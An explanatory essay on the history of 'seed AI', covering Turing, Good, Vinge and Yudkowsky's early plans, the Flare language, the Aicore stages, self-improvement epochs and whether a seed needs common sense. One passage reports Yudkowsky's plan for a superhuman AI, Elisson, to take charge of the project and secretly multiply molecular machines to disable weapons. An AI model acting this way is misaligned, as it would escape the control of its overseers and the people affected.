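# Seed AI: how a self-improving program was meant to reach a singularity, and whether it needs common sense to start

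## What a seed AI is, and what common sense means here

A seed AI is a computer program that starts out less capable than a person and improves by working on itself. After its makers write the first version, the program examines its own code and processes, changes them, and uses the improved version to look for the next change. If the plan works, it eventually surpasses the people who wrote it. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) defined a seed AI as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". He was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation that hoped to build one.

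Recursive self-improvement, the last item in that definition, is improvement that also raises the system's ability to make the next improvement. The early writers on seed AI wanted it as a route to the singularity, meaning the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Their definition leaves open how much the program must know about anything other than itself. It may have to understand cups, weather, money and people's intentions before it can usefully redesign its own mind, or it may only have to understand programs.

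Later definitions are narrower. The community site LessWrong describes a seed AI as a general intelligence that rewrites its own source code "without human intervention". Yudkowsky expected human programmers to do nearly all the work in the early periods, so this definition would exclude his own design for most of its development.

### A program that edits its own search

A simple example helps distinguish learning, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. In his paper on whether machines can think, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) illustrated search with the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A program that starts at 51 and counts upward reaches the answer, 81, on its thirty-first try.

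Suppose the program has three parts. A search procedure lists candidate answers, and a verifier checks them. A verifier is a program or test that decides whether a proposed answer is correct or a proposed change is an improvement. The third part, an editor, proposes changes to the search procedure and keeps those that let it reach correct answers in fewer tries.

If the program only stores the number 81 and returns it immediately the next time, it has learned something in the ordinary sense, but it still searches the same way. If the editor rewrites the search procedure to list only square numbers, the program has modified itself. The search then takes two tries, since 64 fails and 81 passes. A cleverer edit would use the fact that a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by nine. This rules out 64 in advance, so the search succeeds on its first try.

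Through all of this the editor has not changed, so it is no better at finding edits than it was at the start. Recursive self-improvement begins only when the program also improves the editor, for example by adding a rule to look for properties that every correct answer must share before trying changes blindly. Such a rule is a heuristic, meaning that it guides a search without guaranteeing a result. With a good heuristic, the editor needs fewer attempts to improve the search procedure for the next puzzle, and perhaps to find an even better heuristic.

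Turing had already imagined rules of this kind. He wrote that a reasoning machine would need instructions about which method to apply when, such as an instruction to drop a method once a quicker one is available. The teacher might supply some of these, and the machine might produce others by induction from experience. He also addressed the apparent paradox that a machine's rules can change even though they completely describe how it will behave. His explanation was that learning changes only lesser rules, which are meant to hold temporarily, and he drew a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. For a seed AI, the question is how many of the more basic rules it can change too.

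A program can modify itself without improving. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) treats self-modification as its own category, since programmers have long written code that alters itself just to hide how it works.

The puzzle program also runs in a closed loop, meaning it takes in no outside information after it starts. Any arithmetic the editor uses was either put there by a person or derived by the program.

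### From Turing's child machine to the seed

Turing came to the idea of a program that grows because he had estimated the work of writing an adult mind by hand. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people might finish the job in fifty years, provided they threw nothing away. He proposed instead to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that the child's brain contained "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Experimenters would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another, redesigning it themselves. The process would resemble evolution but go faster, because an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can often think of a remedy.

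The same paper contains an early version of the runaway idea, in which Turing compared a mind to an atomic pile. A neutron entering the pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below critical size and grows if it is above. Turing thought most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical, but did not claim to know.

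In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Good's machine starts with the level of ability that a seed AI is supposed to reach eventually. He proposed a research programme about the brain to get to that level. He thought designers would need to understand human thought better, and the machine would need to embody both memory and meaning.

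Recursive self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion, or rapid growth in machine intelligence, only if each improvement leads to enough further ones. In terms of Turing's pile, if each improvement leads on average to half a further improvement, one initial improvement yields two in total, including itself, and the process stops. In a later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky called the key issue the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", i.e. how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its existing gains to improve itself.

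Seed-AI writers used the word singularity in a sense that comes from the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that greater-than-human intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Besides self-improving AI, he listed computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological enhancement of the human brain as possible paths to it. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building an artificial one.

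Vinge's readers disagreed about the step from human-level to superhuman machines. Max More was sure that human-level AI would come, but he doubted that drastically superintelligent thinkers would follow immediately. On 7 September 1998 Yudkowsky answered him on a mailing list with *Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a half-finished document of about 210 kilobytes. One of its joking alternative titles was "The Art of Seed AIs", and its table of contents ran from self-enhancement and a world-model to self-awareness and goals. Yudkowsky gave the core of his reply in a second message that evening, *Human AI to superhuman* (1998). He argued that to rewrite its own program, an AI mainly needs to understand program architecture, and that an AI with human-level abilities would understand it more than well enough. He expected progress to stall until an AI met that requirement and then to move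 quickly.

In that message he also distinguished self-enhancement from self-optimization. He argued that the human brain tunes a subsystem older than humanity but does not redesign the architecture that genes lay down. People are therefore a poor guide to what a self-rewriting mind would do.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

Four years later Yudkowsky generalized this contrast. He divided any self-improving process into an improver and a content base, which is the material the improver works on. Self-improvement is weak when the content grows but the improver stays about as intelligent as it was, and strong when changes to the content also make the improver more intelligent.

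His two examples of weak self-improvement are evolution, which built the human line out of a growing pool of genes, and culture, which humans built out of a growing pool of knowledge. Both processes accelerated, but evolution did not become more intelligent, and the brains that produced modern science are essentially those of the first modern humans. Culture grew exponentially because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire. Acceleration alone is therefore not evidence of strong self-improvement.

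An optimizing compiler can improve itself, but only once. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and an optimizing one also makes those instructions run faster. When it compiles its own source code, it produces a faster compiler. That compiler finds the same optimizations as the old one, so another round adds nothing. In Yudkowsky's description, a system at this level has a limited set of rigid routines and can make no further gains once it has exhausted the opportunities they can reach.

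Self-improvement can be weaker or stronger. When an AI improves one of its components, it becomes part of the cause of that component, and if its general intelligence later increases, it may be able to improve the component again. If it has reworked only a few small parts of itself, these further gains will be small compared with what the programmers contribute. Yudkowsky therefore refused to promise exponential growth early on, when the improver is still very weak. He also refused to treat exponential growth as an upper limit later.

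The line between improver and content is arguably less sharp than he made it. Writing, algebra and the controlled experiment are parts of culture, and they made people better at finding things out without changing anyone's brain. Whether they count as content or as part of the improver depends on how one defines the improver. Current AI systems raise the same difficulty, because many of them rewrite the instructions and tools around a base model (the trained language model on which the whole system runs) without changing the base model itself.

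### Common sense, world models and self-models

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, introduced the phrase "common sense" to the field in a paper he presented at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed a program named the advice taker. A progress report by McCarthy and Minsky describes it as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences, so that the user could state facts and leave the program to work out what to do about them. By McCarthy's definition, a program with common sense can work out, without help, a "sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" from its existing knowledge and from whatever people tell it.

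His example is a man sitting at his desk at home, with his car outside, who wants to get to the airport. Anyone can see that he should walk to the car and drive. To deduce this, a program needs premises that no one would bother to say aloud, such as that a person can walk from a desk to a car outside, and that a car carries its driver with it.

McCarthy's definition concerns drawing consequences and doesn't specify which facts the program must know. In ordinary speech, common sense includes both everyday knowledge of objects, people, causes and purposes and the ability to draw obvious consequences from it. The same paper is also relevant to seed AI because it lists what a system would need to evolve human-level intelligence, including that the improving mechanism should itself be improvable.

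Arguments about whether a seed needs common sense often run together three things that can come apart.

The simplest kind of common sense is knowledge of everyday facts, such as that water runs out of a tipped glass, shops close at night, and people dislike being lied to. A program may store millions of these facts and still be unable to predict what will happen if it takes a particular action.

For that it needs a world model, an internal representation it can use to predict what its actions will do. Vinge explained that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run "what if's" in their heads, while selection has to try each design in the world. But the world being modeled may be tiny. A chess program can work out exactly what position each of its moves will produce without holding any everyday facts.

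A self-model is a system's representation of its own code, processes and abilities. Yudkowsky argued that a symbol for the program itself is not enough to count as one, just as containing the symbol "hamburger" does not give a program any knowledge of hamburgers. He quoted from memory a remark by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that Cyc, Lenat's large hand-built store of everyday knowledge, knew that there was a thing called Cyc but not that it was Cyc. Yudkowsky imagined an AI, Aisa, that records when it uses each of its heuristics and with what result, and can predict from this record which heuristic it will use next. If Aisa then shifts computing power towards the processes that have worked well, the model has begun to guide what Aisa does to itself. He thought that only then does the name "Aisa" mean anything in Aisa's own statements.

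The puzzle program needs a small self-model (a record of how its search performs) and a small world model that covers only numbers. It needs no everyday facts, because its makers have already defined what counts as an improvement, and a few lines of code can check for it. The disagreement is about whether a seed needs such facts when it has to decide for itself what would make a mind better.

### Three answers

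One answer is that a program's makers should give it a great deal of common sense before they expect anything from self-improvement. On this view, a program mostly learns things close to what it already knows, so one that knows little about the world will learn slowly and have little to draw on when it tries to improve itself. Lenat built Cyc on this kind of reasoning.

Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that a small general mind must come first. Seed AI, he wrote, is "not a workaround that avoids the challenge of general intelligence", and it becomes useful only when there is already some intelligence to work with. He wanted all the main parts of a mind present from the beginning, even if crude, so that they formed a "complete but imbecilic mind". This mind would still be complex, unlike Turing's blank sheets, but it would not need to know much about everyday life. One of the parts he proposed was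 a codic modality, a built-in sense for program code comparable to sight.

The remaining answer is that the improvement loop is enough. On this view, a program that can change itself and has a verifier to tell better from worse will develop general ability over many rounds of change, including common sense if it turns out to be useful. The LessWrong definition is close to this view, since it describes a program of "minimal intelligence" that reaches human level and beyond over many iterations. It credits the term to Yudkowsky, although he had explicitly warned against relying on "exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core". The idea has one large precedent in evolution, which Yudkowsky described as design-and-test with zero intelligence. Evolution produced human beings, but it needed an immense span of time and the whole natural world as its testing ground.

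These answers imply different outcomes for real systems. If broad knowledge must come first, a self-improving program that lacks it should stall early, however good its editor is. If the program needs only a small general mind, one with little everyday knowledge could keep improving, but a narrow one could not. If the loop is enough, a narrow program should keep improving as long as its verifier can distinguish better from worse.

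## The route from seed to singularity as it was first planned

The first detailed plan for a seed AI, Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), described a chain of technologies that would start with a new programming language and end with a machine more intelligent than any person. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to sketch a complete path before. His announcement, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), appeared on a mailing list on 1 January and gave 2010 as the target date, provided that work started soon.

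He designed the chain backwards, starting from the finished seed AI, which he had described in 1998. In April 1999 he saw what he took to be a direct path to it from a programming language he was working on.

Yudkowsky chose his target date so that AI would arrive before nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. He expected the military use of nanotechnology to kill most people and perhaps everyone. He thought nanotechnology had an even chance of arriving by about 2010, and he expected AI only around 2020 if nobody intervened. He therefore set 2010 as the deadline for AI and preferred 2005, though he didn't claim that either was the most likely date.

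He also thought a mind was too complex for any one project to write on a realistic budget. Volunteers would have to do much of the work through open-source development, in which anyone may read and improve the code. Companies would join once there was money in it. By his figure, information technology made up half of capital spending in the United States, so an AI that made software cheaper to write could support an industry. An AI that understood programs would also be a step towards one that understood itself.

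### From Flare to AI that helps programmers

The programming language, Flare, would represent a program, its data and eventually a record of its running state in XML, a format that stores information as a tree of labelled elements. Anyone could attach a note to an element without breaking what was already there. Yudkowsky called such a language annotative.

Suppose a seed AI keeps a million memories in an unsorted list and finds one by reading from the top. Each lookup takes about half a million comparisons on average. If the program sorts the list and repeatedly halves the part it has to search, twenty comparisons are enough. To make this change on its own, it has to find the lookup code, identify what that code is supposed to do, and check that the new version still does it.

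Flare would let a programmer attach that information to the code. One note could declare that the lookup code must not alter anything else, and another could hold a set of tests. The program could then edit the code, catch any edit that broke a declared rule, and time how fast the remaining versions ran. The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) describes this procedure but estimates that at least nine-tenths of the work on a self-improving AI has little to do with programming languages. Flare was supposed to make the early steps easier, while the AI was still too weak to decode machine instructions.

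Alongside Flare, Yudkowsky planned Aicore, a general framework for programs that reason. Programmers would write modules for particular subjects, such as chess or cash flow, and Aicore would supply planning, prediction and causal analysis. He hoped it would match or exceed Eurisko, a program by Lenat that Yudkowsky considered the best existing example of a seed AI. The first version, nicknamed Chrystalyn, would be able to make some improvements to itself, but not to change its architecture or learn a new subject independently. All its knowledge of the world would therefore come from modules that people had written.

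Flare and Aicore would then merge in a version named Flare Two. Each library, a collection of ready-made functions, would become an Aicore module that also recorded what its functions were for. With information about the programmer's goals, an AI could use the library by itself and detect when the programmer used it wrongly. Yudkowsky wrote that the language would then have "a certain amount of common sense". This would cover facts about programs, such as the purpose of a function that opens a file, but might not cover cups or people's intentions.

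He expected programmers to adopt these tools because they saved time. Using the tools would produce a growing stock of modules and annotated code, which the next stages needed.

### Sharing improvements and rewriting the compiler

A second version of Aicore would come with a Planetary AI Pool, a central store of heuristics, modules and concepts that AIs had produced. If one copy of the lookup program found that sorting its memories saved time, other copies could download the method and test it. Yudkowsky's example was a word processor that learns to offer the date whenever someone makes regular entries in a document.

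He doubted that the pool would lead to a singularity. The pool would apply far more computing power to adjusting pieces of code, but the AIs in it would have no shared intelligence, so the whole would be no smarter than its best member. He also worried that the AIs would find all the easy improvements in the first two days and nothing interesting after that.

After Flare and Aicore had been in use for a few years, many modules would understand programs written in Flare and other languages. Together they would form a self-optimizing compiler, an idea Yudkowsky credited to Dan Clemmensen, another writer on the singularity. It would translate any program into Flare and turn Flare into fast machine code. Unlike an ordinary optimizing compiler, it would understand a program's logic well enough to write different code that does the same job. It could also translate machine code back into readable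 source code, so the AI could read every part of itself. The lookup program could then rework both its lookup procedure and the software underneath it.

Until this point people would have linked the modules by hand. In Aicore Three, the AI would learn the links by studying which labels and representations resembled each other or varied together. Suppose one module files a memory under "cause" and another files a similar one under "reason". Once the AI has learned that the labels correspond, a question in one module can retrieve a memory from the other. Yudkowsky expected a huge leap in the system's total intelligence, because the modules' abilities would now work together. The programmers would also document Aicore's code in a form the AI understood, so that the AI could improve it.

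By this stage the AI can read and rewrite its own code and draw on improvements found by AIs all over the world, but Yudkowsky thought that these abilities alone probably would not make it take off. He called the ability to work on itself necessary but not sufficient, and said that starting the final rise would also take "a fundamental spark of creativity, of smartness". Without that spark, he expected a superbly optimized design with a few new tricks, rather than a wholly new design with a new purpose. The AI would not be able to do scientific research or hold a philosophical conversation.

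Yudkowsky had no experiment to support this judgment, but it does fit the lookup program. Being able to find any memory almost instantly does not teach a program which memories are worth keeping or what to search them for. He still took the chance of an early singularity seriously enough to want Aicore Three's goals to include nearly all the safety precautions of a full AI.

He also described two developments that the plan did not need. One was computer chips with thousands of processors, which would become useful once compilers could divide work among them. The other was AI that wrote nearly all ordinary software. He feared that this could be nearly as bad as nanotechnology and saw no need to help it along.

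### Elisson and Transcendence

Elisson was to be the full seed AI, and every earlier stage was meant to gather the people, money and experience needed to build it. Its makers would start from the best version of Aicore and draw on what was then known in cognitive science. They would try to reproduce, at least in potential, "every useful detail of human thought". They would also give the system an explanation of itself that it could manipulate, from the low-level code up to the reasons behind the design.

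Elisson would also need a goal. Yudkowsky proposed to explain "better thinking" to it as the ability to represent, predict and manipulate reality better, and to have it judge possible designs for a mind by that standard. By that standard, a faster lookup program counts as an improvement only if it helps the whole system predict and act, and to check this the system must have something to predict. The plan doesn't specify how much everyday knowledge this would take, but tests attached to the code would no longer be enough.

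Yudkowsky argued that Elisson could invent things because, in theory, a massive search through all possible designs would find any innovation, so a self-modifying mind that understands search should be able to innovate in practice. This doesn't follow. The number of possible designs grows so quickly that no computer could try more than a tiny fraction of them, and a mind that understands search still has to know which designs to ignore. His practical answer was that the makers would add the creativity that Aicore Three lacked. He thought this would require the deepest research humanity had ever attempted, and he acknowledged that Elisson might fail and another AI project might take its place.

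He called the final stage Transcendence. It would begin when Elisson rewrote itself with much greater creativity, showed flashes of intelligence, and then reached the limits of its hardware. If its own computers were not enough, the institute would quietly rent the best available supercomputer for a few days, for perhaps two million dollars. If that failed too, the researchers would keep working and try again when a much better machine existed.

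From there Yudkowsky expected Elisson to pass through the human range quickly. Evolution had produced human intelligence without recursive self-improvement, so he saw no reason for a self-modifying AI to level off there. He also claimed that Cro-Magnons are better computer programmers than Neanderthals, and took this as a sign that programming ability rises sharply near the human level. No Neanderthal ever had a computer, so the comparison isn't evidence of how programming ability rises. If Elisson did stop near human level, he proposed to announce it publicly and hope for the best.

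A superhuman Elisson would take charge of the project and develop nanotechnology. Yudkowsky wanted a small laboratory ready in the institute's basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. He guessed that Elisson would need between a couple of hours and a couple of weeks. Its molecular machines would then multiply in secret until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots, and after that people would no longer have to die. He admitted that he was not an expert on nanotechnology, and he developed this end of the plan much less than its beginning, giving no steps between the basement laboratory and the working machines.

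### The epochs of 2002

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky divided progress into "epochs" according to what the AI itself can do. He made separate lists for understanding code, self-improvement and the AI's share of the work, since an AI could be far along in one but not another. He arrived at the epochs by argument, as no working seed AI existed to observe.

The lookup program first changes code without changing the algorithm. It still reads the list from the top, but each comparison takes less time. Later it acquires simple beliefs about what pieces of code are for. One such belief is that the lookup procedure exists to return the memory that matches a cue, so the program can replace the unsorted list with a sorted one that returns the same memory. In 2002 Yudkowsky thought even this step was beyond the AI of the time, at least if the AI had to work it out on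 its own.

In the third epoch of understanding, the program can connect a measure of usefulness with a particular algorithm. His examples of such measures were how fast a concept comes up and how useful it turns out to be. The program might now invent a lookup that first returns memories that helped with similar problems. This version returns different memories from the old one, so the program can no longer judge the change by checking that the results match. It has to find out whether the memories helped. A record of which programs passed their tests may be enough if it uses the memories only to write code, but using them to plan a journey requires some knowledge of journeys.

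In the fourth, the program understands intelligence as the product of the whole system and can trace it down to the source code. It might notice that its plans fail because it recalls situations that look alike instead of ones with the same causes, and write a new kind of recall to fix this. Yudkowsky warned that an AI able to invent algorithms would not necessarily invent better ones than its programmers. He also thought that an AI that started without significant intelligence would never leave the first epoch.

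The epochs of self-improvement describe how far one change leads to others. At first the AI is like an optimizing compiler and soon runs out of improvements. If it can also search among possible changes, it will sometimes find more improvements when given more computing power, but steady gains require exponentially more of it. If the lookup procedure involves ten yes-or-no design choices, for example, the program can test all 1,024 combinations. With twenty choices there are more than a million, and however many the program tests, it will never consider a design outside those choices.

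An AI that understands programming better can always find more improvements than it has time to make, though many may be minor. At this stage, only the programmers can make it intelligent enough to find new kinds of improvement. In the final epoch on this list, the AI's own changes sometimes do this too. For example, if the AI improves its lookup, it might retrieve an abandoned design for planning along with the reason it failed, and might now find a way to repair it.

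At first, a programmer working with the AI was expected to get no more done than one with an ordinary optimizing compiler. Next, the AI would improve a handful of components, perhaps including its lookup, but this would mainly be a sign of progress and would save little labour. Later it would take over a significant part of the programming, while people still provided almost all the creativity behind the system's overall progress. In the last epoch listed, the AI and the programmers would make roughly the same kinds of improvements. The programmers would still be ahead, either because they were better at it, because there were many of them or because the AI was slow.

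Yudkowsky thought an AI could improve on some human work before it matched people in general. Compilers already produce most low-level code because they are fast and don't get bored. He thought a sufficiently advanced AI might apply the same kind of effort to higher levels of design.

His lists stop before the AI catches up with its programmers. In the next epochs, the AI would presumably do as much as the programmers, then more, and eventually continue without them. He left these epochs out because AI researchers treated the subject as taboo after earlier claims of human-level machines had fallen short. He discussed it anyway, but wrote that nobody knew where open-ended self-improvement would begin or how fast it would go.

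### The dates and what became of the project

Two years earlier Yudkowsky had been willing to give a schedule, although he called its figures wild guesses. He hoped to release a first version of Flare within six months to a year. He expected Chrystalyn to do something impressive after two or three years and to have a substantial number of users after four at the earliest. He said this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". For a singularity by 2010, the project would have to complete the rest of the chain in six more years. He estimated that it would need about $100,000 to start, with $300,000 available to cover three years. The money would pay for one developer on Flare and for his own work on Aicore.

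The plan was largely out of date within a year. After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a notice that much of the document was obsolete. He wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the institute did not intend to develop its AI as open source. Instead, a private team would build the seed AI in three stages. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and that it might take fewer resources than he had thought. He kept the old strategy as a fallback.

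The institute still wanted Flare. In the spring of 2001, a reader named Adrian Tymes complained that the plan relied on Flare to solve problems, but that it was hard to see how it would do so without a specification. Brian Atkins (2001), replying as the institute's director in *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*, said that only documents on the institute's own site were sure to be up to date. On 19 April, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote in the same discussion, *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*, that work on Flare could not begin until someone was available to run it full time. He was busy with "Friendly AI", his name for AI that is safe and benevolent towards people.

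Yudkowsky (2001) formally launched the Flare project on 24 July in *Fwd: flare announcement*, with the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin in charge. On its project page, the Singularity Institute (2001) hoped for the first line of code in late August, but thought Flare would probably not be ready when work on the AI began. In that case, the programmers would have to imitate it in Python. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which uses the institute's present name.

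Building the AI also had to wait for money. In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky wrote that he would try to build a mind as soon as the institute found the funding. That November he was looking for new donors to support his own position. The progress he reported to them in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* was in building a movement and in the theory of Friendly AI.

No seed AI had been built by 2005 or by 2010. The project ran short of people and money long before it had a self-optimizing program, so its failure doesn't show whether such a program would have lacked creativity, as the plan predicted. Yudkowsky later wrote on his website that he considered everything he had produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which includes the plan and the epochs.

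## What the first designs put into the seed

Yudkowsky's designs, published between 1998 and 2002, describe a complicated mind with very little knowledge. Programmers would write the machinery for perceiving, comparing and reasoning, and the AI would use it to learn the rest. In 1998 he divided this machinery into modules. By 2002 he had also arranged it in levels and had a clearer idea of what the seed could leave out.

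### Domain modules

In *Coding A Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky designed a mind made of domain modules, or "domdules". Matt Gingell, a reader, objected that this was the traditional AI approach of connecting modules of specialized knowledge to a central model of the world. In *Re: Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (1999) replied that his modules held codelets (small pieces of working code) rather than knowledge. Their domains were things like causality, similarity and reflexivity (the program's dealings with itself), not cars or the French Revolution. He used "world model" to mean the contents of all the modules taken together, not a central component.

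A module for similarity would have to compare any two things the AI could represent, including things its programmers had never thought of. A list of similar things would only record particular resemblances, such as that wolves resemble dogs.

The table of contents of the 1998 design lists four tasks: representing, noticing, understanding and inventing. To see how they differ, suppose the domain is source code and the AI is examining a function that should return the largest number in a list. The function sets a variable to zero, goes through the list, replaces the variable's value whenever it finds a larger number, and then returns the variable.

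To represent the function, the module must store its text and also record which instructions belong to the loop and where the variable changes. Noticing means picking out features of this structure, such as that the variable never goes down, so the result is never below zero. To understand the function, the AI has to connect these features with the function's purpose. The zero is only a starting value, which the first number in the list should replace, but a negative number can't replace it. Given temperatures of −8, −3 and −5, the function returns 0 instead of −3. To invent a repair, the AI works back from the purpose to the code. It could set the variable's starting value to the first number in the list instead of zero.

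Gingell also argued that anyone who had written a program that could improve itself in new and open-ended ways would already have solved the interesting part of the problem. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that writing such a program was "the entire problem of seed AI".

Finding the cause of the wrong temperature takes more than knowledge of code. In *Re: Seed AI* (1999), Yudkowsky wrote that the ability to optimize code would come from several modules working together. One would analyse causes, one would combine parts into designs, one would hold a "soup" of heuristics, and one would deal with code itself. Because these modules also contribute to other abilities, he thought that an AI that improved its causal analysis to debug programs would have better causal analysis for everything else. This depends on the modules being as general as he hoped, and he had no working system in which to check.

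Billy Brown, who also discussed the design with him, asked why anyone should build a self-enhancing AI. Brown proposed a non-sentient tool that could solve many kinds of problems, including how to write better AIs. It would improve less steeply, but he thought people could build it much sooner. The tool would need to understand programs as well as a seed AI does, but it might not need a self-model. This distinction is hard to make in a mind built from modules, because a module that examines the work of other modules is already examining part of the same mind.

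### A sense for program code

Yudkowsky modelled the module for code on human vision. In *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, he credited the vision researcher David Marr with inventing domain modules in advance. Marr described vision as a series of steps that turn a flat image into a model of solid objects, with each step extracting more elaborate features. He called the intermediate stage a 2½-dimensional world. Yudkowsky wanted the equivalent for programs, or "2.5D code".

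Yudkowsky called this the codic cortex, and later a codic modality. In *What is a codic cortex?* (2000), he insisted that it sees code but "doesn't write code". A person sees that a knife has a sharp edge before thinking about what the edge is good for. The AI would likewise see that a program was modular, or that it followed a pointer without checking whether the pointer led anywhere, before judging whether this was good or bad.

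Someone reading a tic-tac-toe program works out what each line does and reasons from there to what the whole program does. Unless the program is very small, the reader loses track and starts to think about what the code is supposed to do instead of what it actually does. An AI with a codic modality would see all the code at once, as far as its working memory allowed. Yudkowsky suggested running each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, to give the AI a statistical picture of what the line does. If some of the test lists contained only negative numbers, the AI would see the fault in the largest-number function as a pattern, without having to reason its way to it.

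Yudkowsky did not count existing programs as examples. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined individual positions but, as Yudkowsky understood it, did not detect features that recurred across its search. Kasparov had no special sense for chess either, but he had formed extremely powerful concepts about what he saw with his ordinary visual cortex. Yudkowsky argued that a sense is useful only as part of a mind that can form concepts from it.

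In 2002 Yudkowsky gave the codic modality the more definite job of recognizing the same program in different forms. His example is the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. An iterative program keeps the latest two numbers and adds them to get the next, reaching the thirtieth number after 28 additions. A recursive program finds the thirtieth number by calling itself to find the twenty-ninth and the twenty-eighth. Most of those calls lead to two more, so in its simplest form the program makes more than 1.6 million calls. The two programs look different, but Yudkowsky wanted the AI to see them as one algorithm in two "orientations", as a person sees the same chess pawn when it tips to the left or right. The AI would still have to notice the difference in orientation, or it would have no reason to replace the slow program with the fast one.

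Yudkowsky concluded that the main job of a sense is to find what stays the same. He took the idea from work on colour vision by the psychologist Roger Shepard. The light reaching the eye from an apple depends on the apple and on the light that falls on it, which changes with the weather and the time of day. A study's 622 measurements showed that natural light varies in only three independent ways. In his account, this is why people have three kinds of colour receptor. Three are too few to tell all natural surfaces apart, but they are enough to correct for the lighting, so the apple looks the same colour at noon and at sunset.

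A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no program, and so no sensory modality for code, can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same thing. Yudkowsky did not intend the modality to work for every program. He warned that one that handled all possible programs equally well was probably extracting the wrong information. Human vision, similarly, works only on the orderly kinds of image that people encounter.

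### Is code an AI's natural environment?

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky called source code "the ancestral savannah of computer-based intelligence". Humans evolved to deal with objects, animals and each other, not programs. He compared a human programmer to someone without a visual cortex drawing a picture pixel by pixel. If he was right, an AI could become a better programmer than its makers while it was still worse than them at most other things, and could then use that skill to improve itself.

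But in a 2002 paper, Yudkowsky ranked code as the hardest of three senses he suggested for a very primitive AI. The other two were for billiard balls that obey Newton's laws and for a Go board of 100 by 100 points. Elsewhere in the paper, he said that a sense for code was unlikely to be attainable in the early stages. It's difficult to learn about code by making small changes because changing a random instruction will usually crash the program, whereas a small disturbance in a brain usually does little harm.

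In *Sensory modality for code*, a reader of the 2002 paper was more optimistic, describing code as a fairly simple environment compared with what people handle by sight and hearing. This is true in one respect, because an AI can have an exact copy of a program, while an eye has to reconstruct objects from the light they reflect. But having an exact copy does not make it any easier to predict what a change to the program will do.

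Speed at writing code does not make up for a missing idea. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* opens with a joke about a programmer who wrote thousands of working lines a day until he learned about loops. A loop makes the computer repeat a few lines as many times as needed, so most of his lines had been unnecessary. A sense for code might help an AI notice the repetition, but the AI would still need to form the concept of a loop.

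### Five levels of organization

Yudkowsky's 2002 design has five levels, each of which needs the one below it, and concepts belong to the third. In one of his illustrations, the AI plays a game where it must discover which objects open a lock. For example, the objects might be simulated billiard balls, and the red ones might open the lock.

The code level is at the bottom and contains the functions and data structures that store each ball's position and colour. The next level up is the sensory modalities, which let the AI perceive a moving ball as one continuing object. Programmers write both levels, but the AI learns its concepts from experience. After several successes, it may notice that the colours of the balls that worked are close together compared with the colours of all the balls. It stores the centre and spread of this cluster as its concept of red. It can then use the concept to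 recognize another red ball or to imagine a blue one as red.

On the next level, the AI combines concepts into a thought, such as "the red ball on the left will open the lock". It invents the thought for that occasion and need not keep it. The top level is deliberation, in which the AI uses a series of thoughts to explain, predict, plan or design something. If the red ball fails, for example, the AI might look for what else the successful balls had in common and choose the next ball to test the answer.

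Yudkowsky thought the most damaging mistake in AI had been to program the higher levels directly and leave out the lower ones. He blamed it for many instances of the "commonsense problem", in which a program seems to need knowledge of endless special cases. He imagined researchers who don't know how addition works and try to build a calculator by storing facts such as "twenty-one plus sixteen is thirty-seven". To cover every pair of numbers that a 32-bit processor can add, they would need about eighteen billion billion entries. A real processor needs none of them because it works on the numbers' binary digits.

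Everyday knowledge about movement may be similar. Someone who has gone from A to B and from B to C has gone from A to C, and a runner who overtakes another on a straight road is now closer to the finish. A program that reasons from stored statements needs a rule for each such case, while a person can picture the road and see the answer. Yudkowsky expected the same of an AI with a visual modality that simulates how things move.

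He admitted that the comparison with addition was partly unfair and did not prove that AI's difficulties had the same cause. It also covers only part of common sense. When he tried to picture a triangular light bulb, he saw a glass pyramid whose edges quickly became rounded, because sharp glass cuts people. A sense of space can supply the pyramid, but he learned about sharp glass from his parents' warnings and experience.

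### Four grades of fit

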